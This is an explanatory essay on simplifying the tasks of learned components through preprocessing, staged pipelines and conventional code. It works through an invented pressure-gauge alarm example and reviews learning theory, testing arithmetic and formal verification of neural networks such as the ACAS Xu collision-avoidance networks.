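# Simplifying the Tasks of Learned Components for Explanation and Assurance

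## What it means to simplify a learned component's task

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. In a car, for example, the software that picks out pedestrians in camera images is usually learned, while the code that calculates stopping distance from speed usually is not. Engineers can train a single model to do a whole job, or they can simplify each model's task by cleaning up the input first, dividing the job into smaller problems, and using ordinary code wherever it can do the work. Dividing the job this way may make it easier to explain what the system does and to justify relying on it, but it takes extra design work and creates new places for things to go wrong.

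An end-to-end model is a single model trained to map the raw input directly to the final output. Task decomposition divides the job into sub-problems, each handled by its own learned component or conventional code. Each step of the divided system is a stage. An interface is the agreed form and meaning of what passes from one stage to the next, such as "one box per pedestrian, in pixels, measured from the top left corner". The values that pass through an interface on a particular occasion are an intermediate output. Preprocessing transforms the input before a learned component receives it, to remove variation that does not matter to the task.

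Assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers often set out the justification as a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Explanation can contribute to that argument. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance from a University of York programme on autonomous systems, treats it as one of several ways to provide assurance. A team might therefore build confidence in an opaque model without explanation, by testing it heavily in a narrow setting. Even a team that understands exactly how a model works might conclude that nobody should use it.

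### One output, or behaviour in general

A local explanation says why a system gave one output, and a global explanation describes how it behaves in general. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the local kind with a person asking why their loan application failed. Its global example is a standard epidemic model, a few differential equations from which anyone can work out what happens for any choice of rates. Ward expects end users to want local explanations and developers mostly to need global ones, because developers have to predict when the model will go wrong.

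Even a large number of local explanations may not add up to a global one. Suppose a model decides loans from 30 yes-or-no facts about the applicant. There are 2^30 possible applicants, a little over a billion, so an analyst who explains 100,000 decisions has covered about one in 10,700. If the model were linear, with each fact adding a fixed amount to a score, 31 well-chosen cases would be enough to work out every weight and therefore the score of every other applicant. Most learned models are not linear. The effect of one fact can depend on the other 29, in which case the decisions the analyst examined do not constrain the model's decisions about other applicants. For this reason, the Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022), a professional network of safety engineers, warns against extrapolating from even a large number of individual cases to behaviour in general. *VINE* (2019), which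 introduces a method for explaining whole regions of the input, raises the same objection to debugging a model from ten random instances out of 100,000 records.

The survey *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) takes the more hopeful view that one can approach a global understanding by aggregating local knowledge, first to the level of modules and then to the whole model. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) does this for text classifiers such as spam filters, but concedes that adding up scores designed for single decisions falls short of explaining the model. An aggregate summarizes only the sampled cases. That may be enough to find out which words matter most to a spam filter, but safety engineers worry about the rare input that the sample missed. The 2021 survey also notes that the reverse is much easier, since anyone who understands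 the whole model can explain any single prediction.

A global explanation can also be wrong. Some techniques produce one by fitting a simpler model to imitate the original, so Ward, in *Interpretability techniques*, distinguishes faithful representations from approximations. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the output. Ward also allows for explaining a system's logic without explaining the models in it, and cites a staged system for reading retinal scans as an example. This is the kind of explanation that task decomposition offers most directly.

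### Four ways to make the task smaller

- Remove irrelevant variation by preprocessing. A program turns every scanned page upright before a model reads the handwriting.
- Put stages in series. One model finds the number plate in a photograph, and another reads the characters on it.
- Give different regions of the input to different models. One model forecasts electricity demand for working days and another for public holidays.
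- Hand part of the job to conventional code. A model recognises the items in a shopping basket, and ordinary code looks up the prices and adds them.

Designers can combine these, and usually do.

*State Beyond Appearance* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates relevant from irrelevant variation in pictures of dials. It describes each picture by its state (what the pointer reads) and its appearance (viewpoint, lighting, reflections, blur). A reliable reader should give the same answer when only the appearance changes, and a different answer when the state changes slightly. General models that accept images and text did poorly on both counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro read 13.8% of synthetic gauges exactly right in clean images and 8.7% when viewpoint and lighting shifted together. Exact agreement is a strict criterion, but accuracy fell even though the shifts did not change the correct reading.

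Preprocessing would remove irrelevant details of appearance before the model receives the image. An alternative is to train the model to ignore them. Hu and colleagues did this with a small model, using more than half a million synthetic training items, and raised its accuracy on the hardest gauge images from 1.0% to 18.4%. Preprocessing typically goes wrong by removing information the task needs, which no later stage can recover. Colour, for example, is irrelevant to a model that reads handwriting but matters on a gauge with a red danger zone.

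### An invented example: the gauge alarm

In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, a camera is pointed at a round pressure gauge, and the system must raise an alarm when the pressure goes above 8 bar. The scale runs evenly from 0 to 10 bar over 270 degrees, so each bar spans 27 degrees. Each colour image is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values.

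An end-to-end model takes all 150,528 values and returns "alarm" or "no alarm". Its developers need photographs with one of those two labels, but they don't have to specify what a needle is.

The staged design has four steps, two of them learned.

| Stage | Kind | Values in | What it passes on | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the dial | Learned | 150,528 | Positions of four marks printed on the dial face (8 numbers) | Draw the four points on the photograph: do they sit on the marks? |
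| Straighten the image | Conventional code | 150,528 plus the 8 | A 64 by 64 grey image of the face, seen head-on, zero always in the same place (4,096 values) | Look at it: is the dial round, and is zero where it belongs? |
| Estimate the needle angle | Learned | 4,096 | One angle, in degrees from zero | Draw a line at that angle over the image and compare it with the needle |
| Convert and compare | Conventional code | 1 | A pressure, and the alarm | Redo the arithmetic |

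The second stage needs no training because it can be computed with geometry. Ignoring lens effects, eight numbers describe how a camera distorts a flat face, and four points, with two coordinates each, determine those numbers as long as no three of the points lie on a line. The last stage divides the angle in degrees by 27 to get the pressure in bar. The alarm sounds above 8 bar, or 216 degrees.

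The first learned stage still receives all 150,528 values, but its task no longer depends on where the needle points. The angle stage receives an input about 37 times smaller, and its images no longer vary in background, position or tilt. Even so, with 256 brightness levels per value, there are too many possible 64 by 64 images to test them all, since their number has nearly 10,000 digits. The staged design does move part of the job into a formula that can be checked completely. In steps of a tenth of a degree, the angle has 2,701 possible values, and a tester can run all of them in under a second. The rest of the job remains in the learned stages, which have too many possible inputs for a complete check.

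The formula also shows how accurate the angle stage must be. An error of 2.7 degrees in the angle produces an error of 0.1 bar in the pressure. If the angle can be shown never to be off by more than that, provided the image has been properly straightened, then an alarm set at 7.9 bar will catch every true pressure above 8. A guarantee like this, stated with its assumptions, is a contract. Real measurements of needle-reading models mostly establish something weaker. *Learning to Read Analog Gauges from Synthetic Data* (2023) reports mean errors of 2.3 degrees for a larger model and 4.46 for a smaller one on 18 gauges at an industrial site. On the invented gauge those would be 0.09 and 0.17 bar, but the contract needs a limit on the worst-case error, which a mean doesn't provide.

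Suppose the pressure reaches 9 bar and the alarm does not sound. An investigator of the end-to-end model has only a photograph and a wrong answer, whereas with the staged design she can go down the last column of the table until something looks wrong. This shows her where the error entered, but not why. For example, the angle model might have been following the needle's shadow all along, which would have produced output that looked right until someone moved the lamp.

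In *Under pressure*, Reitsma, Keller and colleagues (2024) built a six-stage gauge reader for inspection robots at ETH Zurich, dividing the task so that they could detect failures at each step. On head-on images, the stage that finds the gauge never failed, the needle stage failed 2.5% of the time, and the stage that reads the printed numbers failed 40% of the time. When the number-reading stage succeeded, the final reading was off by 1.15% of the scale on average. Over all head-on images that yielded a reading, the average error was 444% of the scale, because a misread number distorts everything computed from it. Dividing the task showed the team which stage was failing, but the system was still unusable on many images.

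The same tests measured the effect of preprocessing. In images that were both angled and rotated, the number-reading stage detected none of the scale markers without correction and 29% after the system corrected perspective and rotation. In head-on images, which needed no rotating, the rotation step lowered detection from 37% to 33% because the system sometimes misjudged the dial's orientation and turned the image the wrong way.

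However, general models have recently become much better at reading instruments. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that scored 86% on the company's own instrument-reading test with no special procedure, and 93% when it could zoom in, mark points and run code to work out proportions. The test may not be representative, and the success rates are not comparable with those of Hu and colleagues. Still, 86% from one general model is a reason not to assume that gauge reading needs a dedicated chain of stages. The intermediate steps did halve the remaining failures. But unless someone fixes the form and meaning of such steps in advance, a person can only read them after the fact, and there is no interface to write a contract for.

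### Choosing which sub-task to learn

The gauge example began with its four stages already chosen. In practice, somebody has to decide how to divide the task, and Lawrence (2019), in *Data Science and Digital Systems*, treats this as the first problem in designing a machine learning system, ahead of data and deployment. He calls the process "pigeonholing" and asks whether the designer can refine the decision into repetitive tasks with well-defined inputs and outputs, and represent each one as a mathematical mapping. To meet these conditions, the designer may have to reshape the problem, for example by choosing different input features or by first running a classifier to filter out exceptional cases.

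For Lawrence, the best cut turns a complicated mapping into a linear one. In the gauge alarm, the mapping from pixels to pressure is very complicated, but the mapping from angle to pressure is linear, and the stages that produce the angle handle all the complexity. He also thinks teams spend too much time arguing about which type of model to use and not enough on whether they have cut the task in the right place. Once the cuts are settled, he would automate the improvement of the models rather than discuss it in management meetings.

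He acknowledges that components in a chain come to compensate for one another, so that a later stage corrects the errors of an earlier one. If the dial-finding stage places its marks slightly askew, for example, every straightened image is rotated by two degrees. An angle model trained on those images will learn to correct for the rotation, and the alarm will work. When an engineer later repairs the dial-finding stage, the alarm will get worse, because the angle model still corrects for a rotation that the label "straightened image" never mentioned and that is no longer there.

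One response is to embrace the compensation and train all the components together on the final result. Lawrence accepts that this can improve performance, but expects it to make the system less decomposable and interpretable, and perhaps less adaptable. His paper is an overview written from experience and reports no experiment on this trade-off, so its size, and whether it always exists, still need to be measured.

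### Three claims, not one

The case for dividing a job bundles together three claims about the stages:

1. Each stage is easier to learn than the whole job, in that it needs fewer examples or makes fewer errors with the same number.
2. Each stage is easier to explain, for single outputs or in general.
3. Each stage is easier to assure.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The dial-finding stage receives as many values as the end-to-end model, and someone has to mark four points on every training photograph instead of labeling it yes or no. That stage could easily be harder to train than the end-to-end model.

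Explanation can fail even when learning succeeds. If developers train both learned stages jointly, the stages adapt to each other to make the alarm correct. The number passed between them may then not be the needle's angle, even though it is labeled "angle" and the alarm is accurate. It can be any quantity that produces the right alarm, including one that carries information beyond the angle, a problem researchers call leakage.

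Assurance can fail even when every stage is accurate and readable, because the people standing next to the pipe depend on the whole system. Suppose each of the two learned stages is right on 99% of images, and an error in either makes the alarm wrong. The system is then wrong on 1% of images if the stages fail on the same ones, and on 2% if they never do. Testing the stages separately can't show which. Worse, the contract for the angle stage assumes a properly straightened image, and perhaps nobody has shown that this assumption holds when there is glare on the glass.

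Learning theory can show that dividing a task helps under stated assumptions, and a controlled comparison can show whether it helped on a particular task. Tests of intermediate outputs can show whether the values at an interface match their labels. For assurance, a formal proof can establish a property of one component over a stated range of inputs, while engineering studies and accident reports can show how whole systems fail and how people trace the fault. Safety guidance can show what assessors ask for, but not whether asking for it makes systems safer.

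## Learning theory: when a divided task is easier to learn

A model can be hard to train because there are too few examples to tell a good model from a bad one, or because the training procedure fails to find a good model even with enough examples. Labels for an intermediate output, such as the needle's angle in the gauge alarm, can help with both problems, though the theorems about the two problems rest on quite different assumptions.

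Theorists measure the first difficulty by sample complexity. This is the number of random labeled examples a learner needs so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its model is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. If the output is yes or no, and some model in the class under consideration is perfect, the number is proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

where d is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs on which its models can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. A class with a large VC dimension contains many models that fit the training labels by luck, and it takes more examples to rule those out.

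### What an angle label adds to an alarm label

Suppose one candidate model for the gauge alarm reads every needle 2.7 degrees (0.1 bar) low. Its alarm output is wrong only when the true pressure is between 8 and 8.1 bar. If the training images are spread evenly from 0 to 10 bar, 1% of them fall in that range. With only alarm labels, a learner needs about 300 images for a 95% chance of getting one that exposes the fault. If the labels also include the needle's true angle, measured to within a degree, one image is enough.

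Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, turn this idea into a general measure. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer, but their definition covers any intermediate value that accompanies a training label. Take the true rule and a rival, and find the probability that the two agree on a random input in both the steps and the answer. The negative logarithm of that probability measures how easily an example separates them. The CoT information, I(ε), is the smallest such value among all rivals whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. For a finite class of |H| models, a learner that keeps any model consistent with every step and answer it has seen needs at most

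(log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples. With answers alone, the denominator would be ε. Since I(ε) is never smaller than ε, the extra labels cannot hurt, and they help a lot when a rival that is rarely wrong about the answer is often wrong about the steps. If the steps have nothing to do with the answer, they don't help at all.

This guarantee assumes that some model in the class gets both the steps and the answers right. Without that assumption, intermediate labels can do harm. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class in which some model gives perfect answers but no model ever gets the steps right. A learner that counts an example as correct only when both match will score every model as equally bad, so it cannot identify the one with perfect answers. On the gauge, this could happen if annotators measured angles in the original tilted photographs while the model received only straightened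 images. The model couldn't reproduce the labels because its input no longer shows the tilt, even though it could have learned to predict the alarm correctly.

### Long chains and short pipelines

The strongest recent results concern systems that apply one function many times. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study a function that reads a string of symbols and appends one more. The function is applied T times, as when a language model generates text, and the last symbol is the answer. If the function comes from a class of VC dimension D, the number of examples needed to learn from answers alone grows at most like D × T. For some classes this growth is unavoidable. With fewer than DT/2 examples, any learner has, for some target function, at least a 0.8 probability of being wrong on a quarter of inputs or more. If the training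 data include every step, the number of examples needed grows only like D × log T.

A chain of 100 visible steps gives the learner 100 small training examples, each a string and its correct next symbol. If the steps are hidden, the learner has to allow for every string the function might have produced along the way, and with two symbols the number of possible strings doubles at each step.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the remaining log T. For two symbols and any class of finite VC dimension, they proved that when the steps are visible, the number of examples needed has an upper bound that does not depend on the length of the chain. They also proved that when only the answers are visible, practically every growth rate between constant and linear occurs for some class, so hiding the steps can greatly increase the number of examples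 needed for some classes and barely change it for others.

Visible steps can also make learning computationally easier, which Joshi and colleagues think is perhaps the bigger advantage. Even with enough examples, a learner still has to find a model that fits them. If this is tractable for a single step, it is tractable for the whole chain when the steps are visible. Joshi and colleagues prove that when the steps are hidden, no efficient algorithm can learn chains of even very simple functions (weighted votes over recent symbols), assuming a standard conjecture that follows from the security of common encryption schemes.

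For a pipeline of distinct stages, like the gauge alarm, these theorems guarantee hardly any worst-case saving in examples. The saving depends on reusing the same function at every step, so that each step is more practice at the same thing, but finding a dial and reading a needle are different functions. Joshi and colleagues point out that with a different function at each step, the number of examples has to grow linearly with the number of steps even when the steps are visible, and that learning from answers alone then needs only about a logarithmic factor more. The computational advantage remains, since each stage can be fitted separately. Some pipelines may also gain a great deal in the way that Altabaa and colleagues describe.

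A whole task can even be easier to learn than its parts. Hanneke and colleagues mention artificial classes with infinite VC dimension for which the two-step task needs no training data, while a single step cannot be learned from any amount. A more familiar example is a stage that encrypts a message followed by a stage that decrypts it. Either stage would be very hard to learn from examples, but together they return the message unchanged.

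### When training cannot find the answer

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would alter the error on a batch of examples, and the training procedure uses it to move all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This fails if the gradient is nearly the same whatever the correct rule is.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) demonstrates the problem with a task in which each input is a set of k small images, each containing one straight line that slopes up or down. The answer is whether the number of downward lines is even or odd. One part of the network scores each image and another part combines the scores. The network found a good solution within 2,500 training iterations for every k tested when it was trained on the slope of each line as well as the final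 answer. When trained on the final answer alone, it succeeded for k = 1 and k = 2 but failed completely at k = 3, even with 20,000 iterations.

Knowing that the number of downward lines among three is odd reveals nothing about the first line unless one already knows the other two, and at the start of training the network knows none of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues quantify this with a theorem about how much the gradient varies as the true slope rule varies. Apart from a factor for the network's own sensitivity, the variation is at most of the order of

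(k log d / d)^(k/2)

where d is the number of pixels per image. With d = 784, and ignoring constants, this is 0.09 for one image and 0.004 for three. The theorem holds for any network architecture, so a larger network would not help. It does assume randomly distributed pixel values and a linear slope rule, which are simplifications. The team therefore also measured the signal in the gradients of the real network at the start of training, and found that for k = 3 and above it was so weak that numerical rounding could hide it.

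Dividing a task helps only if each part is learnable. In a related experiment, the same team trained a network to determine whether the number of ones in an unknown subset of its input bits was even or odd. At around 30 bits, it did no better than guessing, even though the bits had no errors. If a division leaves a problem like this within one stage, perfect outputs from the earlier stages will not make that stage learnable.

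*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) reports a different experiment, which stacked extra modules on top of a network that recognises handwritten digits and trained everything jointly. With one extra module, the system still reached nearly 99% accuracy, though training took much longer. With two, only 3 of 10 runs learned to classify all the digits, with three, one run did, and with four, none did.

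Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, had earlier tested intermediate labels on a visual puzzle. Each 64 by 64 pixel image contains three shapes, rotated and scaled, and the task is to say whether all three are of the same type. The first part of their network outputs 11 numbers for each of the image's 64 patches, and the second part uses all of these numbers to answer the question. In one version, they gave the network hints by training the first part to name the shape in each patch or report that the patch was empty. They also trained a network with the same structure without hints, using only the final answer. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

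| Training images | Test error with hints | Test error without hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

A larger network without hints reached 6.7% error on 80,000 images, while most of the standard methods the team tried, such as decision trees and ordinary convolutional networks, stayed near 50%. To provide the hints, the team supplied about 5.1 million patch labels (64 per image) along with the 80,000 final answers. This took no extra work because a program drew the images, but in most applications a person has to do the labeling.

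Gülçehre and Bengio took their results as evidence that some tasks are hard to learn without guidance. Two years later, Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, reached 1% error on the same 80,000 images without hints. They used a generic network with 98.5% fewer parameters and some newer training techniques, such as rescaling the values inside the network as it learns. A copy of the older network also made progress when they trained it for more than 1,000 passes through the data. Much of the difficulty was therefore due to the training methods of the time.

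Ramapuram and Webb then posed a harder puzzle, in which eight symbols must form matching pairs. A standard image network averaged 79% on it. Their own design reached 100%, again without intermediate labels, because it contained a layer that adds up evidence for each type of symbol across the image. Designers can thus supply knowledge about a problem's structure through the architecture as well as through labels, but such a layer has no agreed meaning that a person could check.

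More recently, *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) studied simple networks that judge whether two items are the same. Networks whose internal representations changed a lot during training learned the task from few examples. Those whose representations barely changed needed far more, and irrelevant features of the input impaired their performance. A setting that controls how training proceeds can thus matter as much as an intermediate label. The result on even and odd counts is less likely to reflect outdated training methods, because it bounds the signal available to any network that learns from the gradient of the final answer. But few practical tasks resemble parity, and an engineer whose end-to-end model fails to train should probably try better training methods before concluding that the task needs dividing.

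### What an early stage throws away

The main theoretical argument against dividing a task comes from information theory. Let X be the photograph, Z whatever the first stage passes on, and Y the correct answer. Any rule that works out Y from Z is also a rule for working out Y from X, since one can run the first stage and then apply the rule. The best possible rule on X is therefore at least as good as the best possible rule on Z. This is a form of the data processing inequality, usually written as

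I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The gap between the two sides is I(Y; X | Z), the information that the photograph would still give about the answer to someone who already knows Z. No later stage can recover it, however good its model or however much data it trains on.

When the gap is zero, the first stage has lost nothing that matters. Cropping away the wall behind the gauge changes Z a great deal but removes no information about the pressure. If the angle stage rounded its output to the nearest whole bar, an output of 8 could mean anything from 7.5 to 8.5, and no later code could determine whether to sound the alarm. A subtler loss occurs when glare covers the needle, because the angle stage still outputs a number and the next stage cannot detect that it is a guess. The designer can fix this by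 widening the interface to include a measure of the angle stage's confidence.

The inequality compares the best possible rules, which training usually doesn't find. When data is limited, a model that receives less irrelevant input has fewer wrong rules it could learn. For example, the VC dimension of a linear yes-or-no classifier is its number of inputs plus one. The straightened dial has about 37 times fewer values than the full photograph, so by the formula at the start of this section, the number of training examples needed falls in almost the same proportion. Real image models aren't linear, so this calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

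In control experiments, Gülçehre and Bengio replaced each patch of the image with a symbolic description, so that the learner only had to compare shapes. When the description gave only the type of shape, a small network with one hidden layer learned the task perfectly after a few passes through the data. When it also gave rotation and scale, in separate fields, one type of network still had no test errors, but a support vector machine, a standard non-neural method, was wrong 35.6% of the time. When they merged type, rotation and scale into a single code with 80 possible values, the same type of network was wrong 22.5% of the time, although the merged code contains the same information as the separate fields. The information a stage passes on and the way it arranges that information can both determine whether the next stage learns, and the data processing inequality does not account for arrangement.

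An end-to-end model is subject to the same inequality, since each layer can only use what the previous layer passed on. But training on the final answer determines what an end-to-end model discards, while in a staged system the designer decides, usually before seeing much data. A mistake in that decision limits the system's accuracy, and more training cannot remove the limit.

### Adding up failures and counting tests

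Suppose the dial-finding stage misses the dial in 0.1% of images, the angle stage gives a wrong angle in 0.2%, and the conventional stages are correct. The system then fails only if at least one of the two learned stages fails. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the system fails on at most 0.3% of images, whether or not the faults are independent.

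Suppose a team wants to demonstrate these rates by testing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, which falls to about 5% when n = 3/p. A team that sees no failures in 3/p tests can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. Showing a failure rate below 0.3% for the whole system takes 1,000 tests without a failure. The dial stage needs 3,000 to show 0.1% and the angle stage needs 1,500 to show 0.2%, so testing the stages separately takes 4,500 tests instead of 1,000. The result is also slightly weaker, because two statements that each hold with 95% confidence are guaranteed to hold together with only 90% confidence.

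Dividing the permitted failures differently makes little difference. The split that needs the fewest tests allows each stage 0.15%, which takes 2,000 tests per stage and 4,000 in total. With k stages and equal shares, each stage must meet a target k times stricter than the system's, so the total is k² times as many tests as the whole system would need. The team could save effort by running the same photographs through the whole system and checking both intermediate outputs. But if 3,000 photographs all produce the right alarm, that alone shows that the system fails less than 0.1% of the time, which is better than the 0.3% they set out to show.

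Dividing the system saves on testing only where stage tests are cheaper or where the team can cover a stage's inputs systematically. Both are partly true of the gauge. A test of the whole system requires a pipe at a known pressure, and perhaps a technician to set it. If that costs £20 a time, 1,000 tests cost £20,000. A test of the angle stage needs only a picture of a dial with the needle at a known angle, which a program can draw for almost nothing. The program can also draw the needle at every tenth of a degree under 20 kinds of lighting, which takes about 54,000 images. These include pressures just above 8 bar, which the alarm exists to detect. The real pipe might reach them once a year, so random photographs from normal operation would hardly ever show them. However, all of this depends on the drawings being enough like real photographs, and somebody has to check that with real photographs.

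Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, claim a much larger advantage for divided systems. Both were at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. They start from the same observation, that confirming a failure rate of ε for an end-to-end model takes roughly 1/ε examples, an enormous number for a self-driving car. They then consider accidents that happen only when several components fail at once. If a car uses several separate methods to detect other vehicles, it misses a vehicle only when every method misses it. If three detectors each fail once in a million cases, and their failures are nearly independent, the chance that all three fail together is about 10^−18. A few million tests per detector are enough to support the one-in-a-million figures, so developers can claim a failure rate far below any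 they could test directly.

The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of the benefit comes from assuming that the failures are nearly independent. With just two detectors, a camera and a radar, testers would need about 3 million camera failures to check that the radar still fails only about once in a million when the camera has failed. At one camera failure per million cases, that takes about 3 trillion cases, as many as testing the joint failure directly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give plausible reasons for their assumptions, for instance that a vehicle right in front of the car is easier to detect than an average one. But heavy snow can degrade a camera and a radar together.

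The argument also concerns redundancy more than division. The failure rates of two end-to-end models could be multiplied in the same way if their failures were independent. The failure rates of stages in series can't be, because any one stage can break the system. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua too add up the failure rates of the parts when they bound the rate for their full system. By their argument, the gauge alarm would gain from a second, quite different pressure sensor, but not from having four stages instead of one.

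### Trained on correct values, run on predicted ones

Adding 0.1% and 0.2% is valid only if the 0.2% describes how the angle stage performs on the images it will receive in use. A team that develops the stages separately may well have measured the angle stage's performance on different images. The natural way to train the angle stage is on images straightened with marks that a person placed. In use, the dial-finding stage places the marks slightly off, so the angle stage receives images that are a little rotated or stretched, unlike those in its training data.

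Suppose the angle stage is wrong on 0.2% of perfectly straightened images but on 5% of images whose marks are two or three pixels out, and that one image in ten is of the second kind. Its real error rate is then 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.68%, more than twice what the whole system was supposed to have. Both teams have still met their own standards, because the dial team counts marks within three pixels as a success and the angle team tested its stage on correct inputs.

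This problem disappears if an intermediate output can only be exactly right or wrong. The first error in any run then occurs in a stage that received correct input, so error rates measured on correct inputs can safely be added. This is the case in the theory of learning from chains of symbols, where *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) both count a whole chain as wrong if any step is wrong. This standard is strict, but it excludes values that are nearly right and still cause errors later, which can occur when the intermediate outputs are positions, angles or probabilities.

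One remedy is to train the later stage on the earlier stage's actual outputs. Gülçehre and Bengio did this, feeding the second part of their network the first part's outputs rather than the true shapes. It is better to use outputs on images that the earlier stage did not train on. A model usually makes fewer errors on its training data, so outputs on those images would be cleaner than the inputs the later stage receives in use. The drawback of this remedy is the compensation between stages that Lawrence described.

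Another remedy is to train the later stage on correct values with errors added. For the gauge, this means moving each mark by up to three pixels in a random direction before straightening the image. The angle stage then learns to handle any dial-finding stage whose marks fall within three pixels, not just the current one. Its contract should also state this tolerance, because "provided the image is straight" is too vague to test. With "provided each mark is within three pixels of its true position", the dial team knows what to deliver and the angle team knows which inputs to cover.

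## Formal verification: what can be proved about a simpler component

Even when a contract states its tolerance clearly, testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Formal verification is the attempt to prove that a component meets its specification on every input in a stated region. A specification defines which outputs are correct for which inputs. For a neural network, the proof is a calculation on the trained weights. This calculation is feasible for only some networks, and how a designer divides a task into stages can determine whether it is feasible for the network in a given stage.

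### Proving a property over a region

A verification query consists of a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier searches the region for a counterexample, an input whose output breaks the condition. If it finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the network. If it shows that none exists, it has proved that the condition holds for every input in the region. The verifier often runs out of time before it does either.

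The search is hard because of the network's activation functions. A common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Apart from these functions, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains, a network is a set of linear formulas, which standard methods handle easily. But each ReLU adds a choice between two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that always solved it quickly could also quickly solve a large family of logic puzzles for which nobody has found a fast general method.

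Verifiers calculate bounds, and they split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. For example, take a network with one input x and two ReLUs that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), where x is between −1 and 1. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1. Each ReLU gives at most 1, so the simplest bound on the sum is 2, which is too loose. The verifier then splits on the sign of x. If x ≥ 0, the second ReLU gives 0 and the sum is x, which is at most 1. If x < 0, the first ReLU gives 0 and the sum is −x, which is also at most 1, so the property holds in both cases.

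In a larger network, each split also tightens the bounds elsewhere, which settles other ReLUs without splitting them. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled the rest.

Proof also gets harder as the number of inputs grows. With five inputs, a verifier can divide each input's range into ten parts and check 100,000 small boxes, and within a small box most ReLUs stay in one case. With the 4,096 inputs of the gauge's angle stage, even halving each range produces 2^4096 boxes. A designer can make proof easier by giving a stage a smaller network or fewer inputs, but this only helps if someone can write down the region and the condition.

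### ACAS Xu: 45 small networks in place of one table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It works from seven numbers: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

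Its developers first stored the scores in a lookup table of over 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. They explored replacing the table with a single neural network, then divided that network's job among 45 smaller ones to make lookup faster. They trained one network for each combination of the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time to loss of vertical separation, for which they chose nine values. Each network receives the other five inputs and has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Together, the 45 networks take up less than 3 MB.

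Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation can't rule out a fault between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore checked ten properties with their own verifier, Reluplex. The table shows seven of them.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (lower is better) | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
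| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
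| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

They proved the other three properties, each for a single network, in another 83 hours. Excluding the queries that timed out, all the verification took about ten days of computing.

The team decided that the 35 failures of one false property were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice and may therefore advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. That property was too strict. The other false property, the last in the table, exposed a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table, and the team planned to retrain the network. They could recognise the fault because the lookup table defined the right answer, but few learned components replace anything so precise.

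These proofs cover what the networks advise, not whether the sensors and earlier processing supply the right seven numbers. They also don't show that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, which Katz and colleagues left for future work. Because the task is divided, the system switches from one network to another as the time to loss of vertical separation runs down, and a proof about one network doesn't limit how much the advice changes at the switch. Katz and colleagues verified only the 45 small networks, so their results don't show how much harder the undivided network would have been to verify.

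### What verification tools can do now

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

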